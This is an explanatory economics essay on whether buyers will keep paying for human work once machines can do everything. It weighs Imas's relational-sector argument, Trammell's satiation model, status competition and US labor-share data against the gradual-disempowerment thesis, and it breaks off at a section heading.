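# Will people keep paying for human work? Human-made goods, services and relationships when machines can do everything

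## What the argument claims, and the three questions it must answer

Economists and other writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what will be left for people to do once machines can do every job. One answer is that buyers will keep paying people because a person is part of what they are buying. A robot could play a sonata exactly as a violinist would, and a chatbot could comfort a widow in the words a priest would choose, but neither would be a person. If this argument is right, demand for human work will survive however good machines become.

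Even sceptics accept a weak form of the argument. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) expects pay for human work to fall toward zero as a share of the economy, but grants that people will probably never pay less to watch humans play football than to watch robots play it. Sceptics dispute the much stronger claim that this kind of demand will be large enough and last long enough to keep people at the center of economic and social life.

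### The thesis it answers

The strong claim responds to the fear of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. People influence these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary, since a firm has to attract workers and a government has to raise taxes from people who earn. If AI takes over the work, people lose this second kind of influence, and the first weakens too, because people who no longer earn have less to spend. The institutions then drift away from what people want, and drift in one speeds up drift in the others, as when companies use their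 new wealth to shape the law.

Life need not feel bad while this happens. In their milder scenario, people stay rich in absolute terms, living on investments or state payments, while human work's share of national income falls toward zero. Artists and writers continue to work in niche markets.

The thesis depends on machines becoming the more competitive choice in almost every role, and Kulveit and colleagues include artistic creation and companionship among these roles. The argument from human demand is an objection to this premise. If the buyer wants a person, a more capable machine is no closer to meeting that demand, so machines don't begin to replace people in roles where buyers want a person.

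### Human-intrinsic goods and full automation

A human-intrinsic good is a good or service whose value to the buyer depends partly on a person having made or provided it. Forethought, which uses the term, gives the example of a concert. Employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, even if robots could produce the same live music with the same imperfections. A good qualifies if the buyer would pay more for the human version than for an identical result from a machine. The human premium is that extra amount, or the higher rating people give when they hear that a person made the same thing.

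The word "partly" matters because most jobs combine several tasks, and buyers may want a person for only some of them. A patient may want a nurse's company but not care whether a nurse or a machine measures the dose. A great deal of present-day work would fail the test altogether. Most people who pay a courier do so because nothing else yet brings the parcel to the door as cheaply, rather than because they want a person to bring it.

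The present importance of human work is weak evidence about its future. Forethought explains that labor has earned a large part of income throughout history mainly because people needed it to produce everything they wanted. Capable enough machines would remove that reason. The argument then depends on labor staying valuable merely because it remains necessary for some of the things people want.

Full automation here means that machines can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as people, so the only remaining reason to hire a person is the wish for a human provider. The definition covers what a provider does and leaves aside who the provider is. If a concert required human performers by definition, machines could never do every task, and full automation would be impossible however capable they became.

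A different argument that human work will survive rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing up the work even when one is better at all of it. This argument would hold even if no buyer cared who did the work.

### The labor share, wages and jobs

The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the owners of capital. Discussions of automation slide easily between this fraction, the wages people earn and the number of people with jobs. The three are related by simple arithmetic:

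$$\text{labor share} = \frac{\text{average pay} \times \text{number of people in work}}{\text{national income}}$$

So the share falls whenever national income grows faster than the total wage bill, whatever is happening to pay or to employment. Take an invented economy of 100 workers, with the same prices throughout:

| | National income | People in work | Pay per person | Total pay | Labor share |
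|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10 million | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million | 60% |
| After, version A | $50 million | 100 | $90,000 | $9 million | 18% |
| After, version B | $50 million | 50 | $180,000 | $9 million | 18% |
| After, version C | $50 million | 100 | $20,000 for 99 people, $7.02 million for one | $9 million | 18% |

In version A, everyone has kept a job and earns 50% more than before, but the labor share has fallen from 60% to 18% because machines have made national income five times as large. The labor share is also 18% in versions B and C, but in B half the workers have lost their jobs, and in C nearly everyone's pay has fallen by two thirds while one star earns most of the total wages.

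Forecasts can therefore sound contradictory when they are not. Forethought expects the labor share to approach zero, but it also holds that, on the most straightforward way of modeling it, wages will rise once machines can do everything people can (though it allows that wages might also fall to zero). It cares about the labor share because a low one would have implications for who has influence over the future and how much inheritance matters. It adds that, for those purposes, a share that settled below 5% would be little different from zero, as would a fairly large share that went almost entirely to a few top entertainers, as in version C.

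### What the US figures measure

The United States in 2026 is a mild real example of version A. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labor share in the nonfarm business sector was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Yet over the preceding year, hourly compensation rose 1.0% after inflation and total hours worked rose 0.2%. As in the table, the labor share fell because the wage bill grew more slowly than output. Without adjustment for inflation, hourly compensation grew 4.5%, which together with the extra hours made the wage bill about 4.7% larger, while the dollar value of the sector's output grew by about 6.5%.

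The other 47% of output, which does not go to labor compensation, includes depreciation, taxes on production, interest and rent as well as profits (Nordqvist 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*).

A lower figure circulated in December 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that the country was on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929. But the official yearly table, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, gives 49.5% for 1929 itself, so 2026 would be the first such year since 1929, not the first on record. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970, according to the same table.

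Kulveit and colleagues put the US labor share at around 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. Their 60% and the 49.6% are different measures, so the gap between them does not mean that the share fell ten points in under two years. The 49.6% counts only the compensation of employees. The 60% rests on the Penn World Table's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, which also treats part of what self-employed people earn as payment for their labor. For 2023, the Penn World Table has 56.8% and the latest revision from the Bureau of Economic Analysis has 51.5%, so the choice of measure makes a difference of about five points in a single year.

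"Remarkably stable" is also a slight overstatement. The Penn series starts only in 1950, and it fell by eight percentage points between 1970 and 2023. The employee series fell by about seven over the same years. Most of this slow decline came well before AI could do much office work. Employee compensation was already down to 52.2% of gross domestic income in 2014. The recent lows are therefore weak evidence of what AI has done so far.

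They are even weaker evidence about human-intrinsic goods. All three measures combine the pay of concert pianists and couriers, so they show the labor share's level before full automation but not how far it would fall.

### Why a buyer might want a person

Where it stops depends on how many purchases are like the concert, and that depends on why people prefer a human. The economist Daniel Susskind sorts the reasons into three kinds: aesthetic, achievement and empathy.

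One reason to pay for human work is aesthetic. A visitor to the Sistine Chapel admires the ceiling and also the fact that a man painted it. People buy hand-tailored suits and hand-brewed coffee for the same reason, at lower prices. A perfect machine copy would lack the history the buyer cares about.

Achievement reasons concern human limits. Spectators watch a sprinter because she runs about as fast as a human body can, and a faster robot doesn't diminish her achievement. The most common example is chess, which kept its audience after computers had beaten the best players.

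Susskind's example for empathy is a person near death. Such a person may want help to die well, which a machine might one day give better than any nurse, but they may also want somebody to feel their suffering and not merely recognize it. Susskind holds that AI has made great progress at recognizing emotions and none at feeling them, and that this will not change unless someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. This reason seems the most open to dispute of the three. Nobody can check directly whether a companion feels anything, so demand depends on what buyers believe about machines, and those beliefs may change.

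Susskind also warns against overestimating how many jobs depend on empathy. Accountants used to sit down with their clients, and cashiers used to chat. Many customers still moved to tax software and automated checkouts, because they wanted a completed return and a bag of groceries rather than the personal contact that came with them. Human warmth in a job today is therefore poor evidence that its product is human-intrinsic.

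All of these are preferences, and people will give up only so much to satisfy a preference. Someone who likes a human barista will accept somewhat slower or more expensive coffee, but will use the machine if the difference grows too large. Believing that a human *ought* to do the job is different from having a preference. Someone who thinks that only a person may send another person to prison will want that rule to apply even to defendants who would much rather face a machine. The usual reasons are that only a human can answer for the verdict, or that a judge should be the same kind of being as the defendant.

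How well such a belief withstands better machines depends on the reasons for it. If someone wants human judges because humans can explain their decisions, a machine that explained its decisions more clearly would remove the objection. If the belief is only about who decides, no improvement in the verdicts can refute it, although Susskind suspects that very large improvements would test even the purists. In practice, the two attitudes are hard to tell apart, since a patient who insists on a human doctor may not know whether the reason is a preference or a moral belief. Preferences affect the economy through what people pay, while moral beliefs often affect it through laws that require a human, which can keep people in work even if no buyer wants them there.

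### Size, durability and power

The strong claim is that human-intrinsic demand, meaning demand for things because a human provides them, will keep people central. Whether it holds depends on three questions. What share of all spending would go to such things? How long would the demand last once machines have improved further and buyers have grown up with them? And would earning a living this way give people any leverage over companies and governments?

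A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. The niche could be large but short-lived if people who had human teachers and doctors as children spent heavily to keep them, but their grandchildren didn't see the point. It could also last for centuries but stay tiny, if a few devoted listeners kept paying for string quartets while nearly all other spending went elsewhere.

The argument is even further from showing that people would keep power. In version A of the table, people earn more than ever but receive less than a fifth of national income. Even if their share were much larger, it could go mostly to performers and carers while companies, tax offices and armies ran without human staff. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such institutions stay responsive to people because they need them.

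## The case that spending will move toward human work

As people get richer, they change how they divide their spending among different goods. The economist Alex Imas uses this fact in *What will be scarce?* (2026) to argue that human-intrinsic goods will remain a substantial part of the economy after automation. Imas calls the part of the economy that supplies these goods the relational sector. Imas has since become director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can).

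The argument starts with how industry separated products from their makers. Before factories, a buyer usually knew the weaver who made a shirt, and the weaver's reputation came with it. Factories broke the craft into standard steps, and buyers stopped caring who performed them. Imas calls the products of this system commodities. Capable enough machines would replace the last people who make them. Many forecasts of mass unemployment end there, but Imas also asks what people will do with the money they save when commodities become cheap.

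Relational work includes much more than art. Imas counts teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hotel staff as relational workers. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas said that ballerinas were the wrong example and suggested doctors instead. A doctor's job would still be relational if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, as long as patients paid more to have a person do that part. This definition makes the sector broad, but it also means that a relational job could need far fewer human hours than it does today.

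*Someday we will all be artists*, by Imas, recounts a related point from Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy. If a craftsman spends 40 hours on something a robot could make in four seconds, the customer may be paying for exactly those hours, even though an engineer would see them as wasted. Krier adds that provenance, the true record of who made a thing and how, stays scarce even when machines can copy the thing perfectly. Imas also reports the researcher Saffron Huang's picture of what such an economy might look like, in which automated factories make goods cheap, most spending goes to services led by people, and today's luxuries become ordinary.

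### How cheap machines could raise spending on people

The argument is modeled on farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent what they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. Farming shrank as a share of the economy because it became so productive. Imas expects the same to happen to everything else that machines become able to make.

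A hypothetical household spends $50,000 a year, $40,000 on things machines can make and $10,000 on human services. Automation halves the price of the machine-made things. The household can now buy everything it bought before for $30,000, leaving $20,000. Its real income has risen, though its money income is the same. If it spends half of the $20,000 on human services, their share of its budget doubles from 20% to 40%. Even if it spends all $20,000 on more machine-made things, the human share stays at 20%.

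How people spend such savings depends on income elasticity, which measures how fast spending on a good grows as income grows. If a household's income rises by 10% and its spending on restaurant meals rises by 15%, their elasticity is 1.5. A good with an elasticity above one, which economists call a luxury, takes a growing share of the budget as income rises. Imas argues that relational goods have especially high elasticities, partly because people want things that others cannot have, a desire that is hard to satisfy.

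Cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in a 1965 paper on the performing arts, adds to the effect. A Schubert string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more per hour. Musicians' pay has to roughly keep up with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more and more expensive relative to factory goods such as shirts.

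People usually treat this as a problem, since it makes schools and hospitals steadily more expensive. Imas calls it "a feature, not a bug", because the high prices of human services also provide income for the people who do the work. Better machines would not replace those people as long as customers wanted a person to provide the service.

### What past growth tells us

Each step is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how strongly income changes what people buy. The main evidence comes from *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021), which tries to separate two reasons why economies moved from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Richer people want different things (the income effect), and goods with fast-growing productivity became cheaper relative to the rest (the price effect). The paper fits a model of demand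 that allows for both effects to data from 39 countries since the Second World War. Many earlier models assumed that the income effect fades as people get rich. This model lets it continue at every level of income, and the effect showed no sign of fading quickly in the data.

Comin and colleagues concluded that income effects explain most of the shift within countries. The figure Imas quotes, over 75%, appears in a 2019 revision of their working paper, and their June 2020 manuscript lowers it to over 73%. For jobs in services relative to manufacturing, prices alone accounted for 27% of the change their model predicted within countries, and incomes alone for 84%. These shares add up to more than 100% because prices and incomes moved together. The 73% is the share left for incomes when all of the overlap is attributed to prices. For farming relative to manufacturing, prices alone accounted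 for 2%.

So the estimate is cautious by the standards of their own model, but the economist Timo Boppart, using US data and a different model of demand, found that income and price effects were about equal. Comin and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to Boppart's assumption that buyers respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows. The income effect is large in both models, and its exact share matters less to Imas's argument than what people bought with their higher incomes.

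For the average US household, Comin and colleagues put the income elasticity at 0.37 for agricultural goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. Services include phone contracts and bank fees as well as nursing, and the figures don't separate services that people buy for the human contact from those that merely happened to need workers. An elasticity of 1.20 would also be too low to transform the economy by itself. Suppose relational goods take 20% of a household's budget and have that elasticity, with prices unchanged. If the household's spending grows tenfold, their share rises only to about 32%. Imas's argument therefore depends on relational goods being stronger luxuries than services in general, or on cost disease accounting for much of the shift.

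Cost disease raises spending on human services only if customers keep buying them as they get more expensive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5, a doubling of the relative price cuts the relative quantity by about 30%, so relative spending still rises by about 40%. If it is above one, relative spending falls. Comin and colleagues estimate it at 0.26 among US households and 0.57 across countries, which supports Imas's argument. But their estimates cover substitution between broad categories (farm goods, manufactured goods and services), which are poor replacements for one another. An AI tutor is a much closer replacement for a human tutor than a refrigerator is, so buyers may switch from human to AI services more readily than these figures suggest.

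Imas also points to what rich households buy today. In the US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2022, the highest-income fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. Imas reports that the gap was much wider for in-person dining, entertainment and education, and that, according to the economist Joachim Hubmer, richer households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods in general. This pattern is consistent with human service being a luxury. But diners also pay for food and location, and school fees buy a qualification as well as teaching, so the survey cannot show how much of the extra spending was for human service.

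In the conversation with Patel, Imas acknowledged that economists have no data on which jobs are relational, and described the study that would be needed. Researchers would offer people several versions of the same service, one fully automated and others with a person doing a particular task, and measure how much more people would pay for each human part.

### Why a mild taste for human work could be enough

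Under full automation, factory wages could no longer raise musicians' pay, as they do in the cost-disease account, because factories would have stopped hiring people. If human work stayed expensive, it would be because the supply of people is limited while the supply of machines is not.

The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote Forethought's sceptical essay, gives the clearest demonstration of how powerful this reason could be. Trammell imagines that people consume two things, machine-made goods $K$ and human work $L$, and that their satisfaction is

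$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

The first part rises toward 10 as machine goods become plentiful but never passes it, and the second part never passes 1. Human work can therefore offer at most a tenth of what machines can. These consumers have only a mild taste for human work and can live well without any.

Prices follow marginal utility, which is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. If a unit of human work gave twice as much extra satisfaction as a unit of machine goods but cost the same, people would buy more of it until its price had doubled. The marginal utility of machine goods here is $10e^{-K}$, and that of human work is $e^{-L}$. Multiplying each by the quantity gives the spending on it, so

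$$\text{labor share} = \frac{L e^{-L}}{L e^{-L} + 10K e^{-K}}$$

Now let $L$ stay at 1, because the number of people does not change, and let machine goods grow:

| Machine goods ($K$) | Value of one more unit of machine goods | Value of one more unit of human work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.37 | 99% |

At $K = 1$, a unit of human work is worth a tenth of a unit of machine goods. At $K = 10$, it is worth about 800 units, although people like it no more than before. They have so many machine goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them, and the price of machine goods falls much faster than their quantity rises.

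Spending is a poor guide to benefit in this economy. At $K = 10$, people spend 99% of their money on human work but get about 94% of their satisfaction from machines. Similarly, people in a rainy country need water to live but spend very little on it.

The strength of the taste for human work hardly matters in the long run. If human work could offer at most 0.01 instead of 1, a taste a hundred times weaker, the labor share would still reach 99%, but at about $K = 15$ instead of $K = 10$. With these preferences, the labor share falls until $K$ reaches 1 and then rises, so a falling share today would not rule out a high one later.

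The same example shows how human work can be a luxury. When $K = 5$, the average person spends about half of their budget on human work. Someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys none, because machine goods still give them more for their money. As a person's budget grows without limit, the share going to human work rises to around five sixths. Poor and rich people have identical tastes and differ only in how many machine goods they already have.

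All of this depends on satiation, the assumption that people eventually have nearly enough of what machines make. Trammell shows that any similar curve with a ceiling gives the same result, so the number 10 and the exponential form don't matter. Without a ceiling, the result disappears. If satisfaction from machine goods were $10\ln K$, which grows ever more slowly but without limit, each doubling of $K$ would halve the value of one more unit. Spending on machine goods would then stay constant, and the labor share would stay at about 3.5% however many robots there were. If satisfaction grew any faster than a logarithm, the share would fall toward zero.

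A ceiling on demand is plausible for a fixed list of goods. Someone with warehouses full of cars, clothes and fresh food would probably prefer one concert ticket to twice as much of everything. But the list may grow, and Trammell is sceptical largely because machines could keep inventing goods that no quantity of the old ones could replace.

### How much Imas claims

Imas predicts which sectors will grow once commodities are cheap, but says that the labor share of income may well shrink. Land, energy and computing power could also take much of that income. The relational sector could grow from a tenth of all spending to a third while the overall labor share fell, if machines took over nearly all the paid work in the rest of the economy.

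In the essay, Imas also makes the stronger claim that the nature of this demand will keep labor a substantial part of the economy. Imas later qualified this in the conversation with Patel, granting that if machines bring new kinds of goods fast enough, and human services do not diversify in the same way, the labor share goes to zero even though people get all the relational goods they want.

The argument also fits rich countries best, because it depends on customers who can pay for human service once their basic needs are met. Many poorer countries have built their economies on making commodities for richer ones, and automation threatens that income before their citizens can afford many teachers, therapists or tailors. Imas calls their prospects potentially more worrying.

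### Where the customers' money comes from

The invented household above kept its $50,000 income while machines halved the price of what it bought. That is a generous assumption if the machines have also taken its members' jobs. Imas considers the risk that total demand could fall and the economy could shrink if most income goes to owners who already have all they want and displaced workers have nothing to spend. Imas argues that owners will not run out of wants, because they will keep finding human services to buy, and this spending will pay other people's wages.

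Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research organization, relies more on governments. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Ozimek points to jobs that machines could have taken over long ago but haven't, such as bar pianist and waiter, and concludes that customers value "the human touch". Ozimek thinks it is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer, but notes that evidence is hard to find.

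Imas needs the human touch to be more than a normal good. A normal good has an income elasticity above zero, but its share of the budget grows with income only if that elasticity is above one. Food is a normal good, with an elasticity of about 0.37 in the American estimates, and its share of spending has shrunk for more than a century. If the elasticity for the human touch is between zero and one, a richer society will buy more of it but spend a declining fraction of its income on it.

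Ozimek aims only to show that enough demand for human work will remain for policy to build on. He concedes in his essay for EIG that AI could push the value of many people's work below the lowest wage they would accept, especially if one career after another disappears quickly. In that case, he would have the government redistribute income, using the growth that AI brings to pay for it. Millions of households would then have more to spend on restaurants, personal trainers and handmade goods, which would create some jobs directly.

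If those jobs paid too little, or if people with a guaranteed income saw less reason to take them, the government would add a wage subsidy, which Ozimek has proposed with a colleague, Ben Glasner. Suppose a family will pay a music teacher $15 an hour and the teacher will not work for less than $20. The lessons will take place only if the government adds the missing $5. The subsidy covers the gap between what the customer offers and what the worker will accept, so it costs little if customers will pay almost enough, but a great deal if they hardly want the service. Ozimek's plan therefore depends on some real demand for human work surviving.

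Ozimek calls redistribution a political challenge rather than an economic one, and a much richer country could indeed afford it. But many of the jobs would still depend on governments choosing to share the gains, and gradual disempowerment would make that choice less likely.

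## The case that competition for status will keep human time valuable

Imas expects spending on human work to grow partly because people want things others cannot have. Some writers rely on this reason alone. Someone who wants a warm coat is content once it is warm enough, but someone who wants a better coat than the neighbors have may never be, because the neighbors can buy new coats too. If people compete in this way by hiring one another, demand for human work could continue even after there is no practical need for it.

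### Why the demand for rank has no ceiling

The American economist Thorstein Veblen gave the classic account of competition for status in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that people win esteem by being richer than those they compare themselves with, but soon get used to a new level of wealth and try to get further ahead. Even a society rich enough to feed and warm everybody could not make everybody richer than everybody else. Wealth also earns esteem only when other people can see evidence of it, so the rich buy visibly expensive things, a practice Veblen called conspicuous consumption.

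Handmade goods show status well. Veblen compares a hand-wrought silver spoon costing ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminum one costing ten to twenty cents, which may work better as a spoon. Owners of the silver spoon think they are enjoying its beauty. But Veblen guessed, without measuring it, that their pleasure would fall by 80 or 90% if the spoon turned out to be a good machine-made imitation. Buyers value the small irregularities of handmade goods as proof that they were expensive to make. What counts as proof changes with prices. Veblen's contemporaries liked to dine by candlelight, but he noted that nobody had found it so pleasant thirty years earlier, when candles were the cheapest light.

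The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) distinguishes the different senses in which writers have since used it. Hirsch meant scarce things whose supply can hardly grow without spoiling them, such as Old Master paintings, unspoiled landscape and leadership jobs. Economic growth produces more cars but no more coastline, so the coastline goes to the highest bidders. If everyone's income doubles, the same people get it at a higher price. The economist Robert Frank uses the term for goods whose value depends heavily on how they compare with others of their kind, such as a nice suit or a good school. This is now the usual sense in economics.

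A place at the top of any ranking is positional in both Hirsch's and Frank's senses. Builders can put up more large houses as the economy grows, but only a tenth of all houses can be among the largest tenth.

Human time is scarce in Hirsch's sense, whether or not anyone wants it for status. If everyone works 40 hours a week, the average person can command only 40 hours a week of other people's work, however rich the society becomes, and some people can command more only if others command less. Hirsch drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who counted Old Masters, and mansions and private parks that need a large staff, among the pleasures that only a minority could ever have.

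In Trammell's model, labor's share of income rises because people eventually have nearly enough of what machines make. The wish to outrank others has no such limit, but it helps workers only if people compete by buying human work. If they compete by buying machine-made goods, their spending will enrich whoever owns the machines.

### If machines made everything for nothing

The economist Vincenzo Alfano and the philosopher Pietro Maffettone argue that enough automation would push people who want status toward human work. They imagine a machine that can produce all goods and most services at no cost. Only some people have one at first, but later everyone does. In the first stage, the most popular goods become free and whatever still needs labor becomes relatively expensive, as in cost disease, so demand for labor may well fall for a time.

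Once anybody can have a perfect copy of a product by asking a machine for it, machine-made things no longer show anything about their owners. Alfano and Maffettone's example is a pair of Prada sneakers that sells for €870 and is no better than much cheaper shoes, apart from the visible logo. Wearing them would impress nobody if everyone could have a pair. People who still want to stand out have to turn to something machines cannot multiply, such as human time, since each person still has only 24 hours in a day. A shirt that took somebody a week to sew would show that its owner could claim a week of another person's life.

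The tailor who sews the shirt also has a machine that provides free goods, so has no reason to work for them. But the tailor still lacks other people's time, and might sew in exchange for singing lessons. Since few singing teachers happen to need a shirt, the tailor might instead work for money to spend on lessons. Alfano and Maffettone conclude that wages, money and labor markets would all survive.

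This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks free production must end paid work. But as a forecast of labor's share of income, it assumes much of its conclusion, because if everyone owns the machine and its products are free, nearly all remaining spending must go to human time or to things like land. Expensive machine-made goods can still confer status if a few companies own the machines and charge for what they make. Alfano and Maffettone also accept that their argument would fail if the machine could copy people.

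Some evidence suggests that goods lose their appeal as they spread. Bursztyn and colleagues found that when a bank lowered the income needed for a credit card, more of its existing cardholders wanted a more expensive and exclusive one. This is what the thought experiment predicts when a status symbol becomes common, but the new card involved no more human time than the old one.

### What people pay when others are shut out

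Imas and the economist Kristóf Madarász tested a more specific idea, that people value an object more when others want it and cannot have it. In the model of Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, the most that person $i$ will pay is roughly

$$b_i = v_i + \alpha \max_j (v_j - v_i,\ 0)$$

Here $v_i$ is what the object is worth to $i$ for its own sake, $v_j$ is what $i$ expects it would be worth to each person who is barred from buying it, and $\alpha$ is how much $i$ enjoys their unmet desire. Suppose Ann would pay up to $4 for a print and her $\alpha$ is 0.5. If she learns that someone who values it at $10 cannot have it, she will pay up to $7. If that person values it at only $3, her limit stays at $4.

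Two of the four studies took place in a laboratory, where each participant had $15 and could spend it on a T-shirt designed for the experiment. In the first, participants wrote down the most they would pay and the experimenter drew a price at random, so the best strategy was to answer honestly. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die in front of everyone to bar one, two or three people from buying. The second study used the same kind of exclusion in auctions for a single shirt.

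The other two studies were online and fully anonymous, and the object was a print of a painting by one of the researchers. In the third study, each buyer was in a group of four and made a separate offer for each of three scenarios, in which one, two or all three of the others would face a coin flip that could bar them from buying. In the last study, 100 people made one offer for a scenario in which everyone could buy and another for one in which only 60 of them, chosen at random, could.

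| Study | Participants | What exclusion did |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt, in person | 118 | Median offer rose from $2.50 to $5; average rose by nearly 50% |
| T-shirt auction, in person | 274 | Average bid rose by $0.78 |
| Art print, anonymous | 446 | Average offer rose from $3.67 to $4.35 when three others, not one, might be barred |
| Art print, anonymous | 100 | Median offer rose from $4 to $6; average rose by $0.91 |

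In the first study, willingness to pay doubled only at the median. An earlier version of the paper, *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2020), reports that average bids in an auction with four bidders were "almost double" when two other people had been shut out, compared with when nobody had. The average effects in the anonymous studies were smaller, and Imas and Madarász allow that excluding people face to face may have enlarged the effect in the first study.

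Their control groups make the explanation more convincing. In some auctions, the experimenter barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and bids stayed close to those in auctions open to everyone. The $4.35 in the table comes from buyers who knew the others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Among buyers who knew the others wanted it no more than they did, exclusion had no significant effect. In the last study, 53% of people offered more when others were shut out, 25% offered the same and 22% offered less.

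These studies don't test whether people prefer human work. Everyone in a given study bid for the same kind of shirt or print, and only the exclusion of other buyers varied. A seller can create scarcity by excluding buyers from anything. Imas and Madarász mention streetwear that the brand Supreme deliberately sells in small quantities, and luxury brands that destroy undamaged stock to stay exclusive. A limited-edition handbag made by machine could satisfy the same desire, and the profit would go to the brand's owner.

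Human time does have one advantage under their theory, because it can't be copied. Excluding buyers adds nothing to a product's value if those buyers can get a perfect substitute elsewhere at the same price or less. Anyone with Alfano and Maffettone's machine could copy the limited-edition handbag, but not a week of a tailor's time. The advantage would be smaller if trademarks and patents stopped people from copying, or if buyers refused to count a copy as the real thing. Imas and Mandel later used art prints to test the separate question of whether exclusivity adds more to the price of human work than to the price of machine work.

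### Other things are scarce too

Other scarce goods would still compete with human time as status symbols, even if every handbag could be copied for free. Alfano and Maffettone use Van Gogh's paintings as their extreme case of fixed supply, and Forethought lists natural beaches and historical artifacts among the goods that will stay scarce. Someone seeking status could buy a stretch of coast instead of hiring staff.

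Rich people can spend enormous fortunes on paintings and antiquities without lowering labor's share of national income much. When one collector sells a Van Gogh to another, national income includes only the dealer's fee, and the seller can spend the proceeds on something else. A personal chef, by contrast, has to be paid every month, and each payment adds to labor income.

Competition for land is harder to dismiss. National income includes rent, along with an estimated rent for homes occupied by their owners. If the rich compete for coastline, its rental value will rise, and landowners will receive a larger share of national income. Harrod's mansions needed gardeners as well as land, but robots could do the gardening. The owners would keep human gardeners for status only if employing people impressed their neighbors more than using robots did.

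### Competing in wealth itself

In the essay for Forethought, Trammell expects status competition to lower the labor share in the long run. People can show off with a useless monument or an entourage, but also by owning something productive that others admire. Trammell's examples include sports teams, racehorses, famous restaurants, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin. In the purest case, people compete to rank higher on the list of the world's richest.

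People who compete like this keep their money invested, so they own a growing share of the wealth. Suppose two families each own $1 billion of machines that earn 10% a year. One spends 8% of its wealth each year on human service, the other spends 1%, and both reinvest the rest. After 50 years, the first family has about $2.7 billion and the second has about $74 billion. Their combined spending on human service has risen from $90 million a year to about $960 million, but it has fallen from 45% of their investment income to about 12%, because the family that spends the smaller share on human service now owns nearly all of their combined wealth. Trammell notes that, once machines can build machines without human help, two people competing to own the most could in principle be enough to push the labor share to zero.

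Veblen anticipated part of this argument. He granted that a race for wealth alone would make people hard-working and thrifty, but said the rich also have to display their wealth, which costs money. A published list of billionaires now does this for free. Yet people who could publish their incomes still buy real diamonds that few onlookers can tell from fakes, and Imas and Madarász take this as a sign that luxury is about more than proving one's wealth. Some of Trammell's trophies also need people specifically, as a football club needs human players, though others, such as a rocket company, do not.

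These replies suggest that some rich people will keep spending on human service. But wealth would still pass to people who spend less on such service, unless the thrifty had extravagant heirs or governments taxed large fortunes. Trammell's argument is therefore stronger over very long periods than over the next few decades, when many of the richest people will still like to spend their money.

### A contest with no overall gain

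Even if the rich compete by hiring people, their total standing cannot rise, because one person moves up only when another moves down. Hirsch thought this was why growth disappoints, since people work and study longer to reach positions that their parents reached with less effort. The same reasoning raises the worry that people would give up their leisure merely to help the rich outrank one another.

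When people buy human work to gain status, their gains in rank cancel out. This casts doubt on the value of the work, but not on the prediction that it will exist, and the workers still earn an income. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a limited supply but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. Alfano and Maffettone argue that status contests are most harmful when they use up resources that people need for something else, and that free production in their imagined world would remove most of that harm. Workers who could live comfortably without a job could also turn down bad ones.

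That reply works only if the workers have free goods to fall back on. If they depend on wages, the rich will be competing for status by hiring people who cannot afford to refuse the work. Governments may also tax wasteful contests for status. Frank has long argued for discouraging them with a consumption tax, which applies to what people spend but not to what they invest. It would make hiring a personal chef more expensive but would not affect competition to own the most machines.

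## The case that human work will shrink as a share of the economy

Economists' standard models of automation predict that labor's share of income will fall toward zero once machines can do everything people can. Trammell explains that machines will come to far outnumber people and so account for most income, just as people outside Italy together earn far more than Italians do. A taste for human work could prevent this. In Trammell's example of consumers who had nearly enough machine-made goods, even a mild taste for human work brought the labor share close to 100%.

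In most of his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Trammell argues that this exception will probably not hold. He gives several reasons besides competition through investment, and any one of them might be enough, because the labor share approaches zero if even one thing that machines provide comes to dominate spending.

### Scarcity, contests and wants without limit

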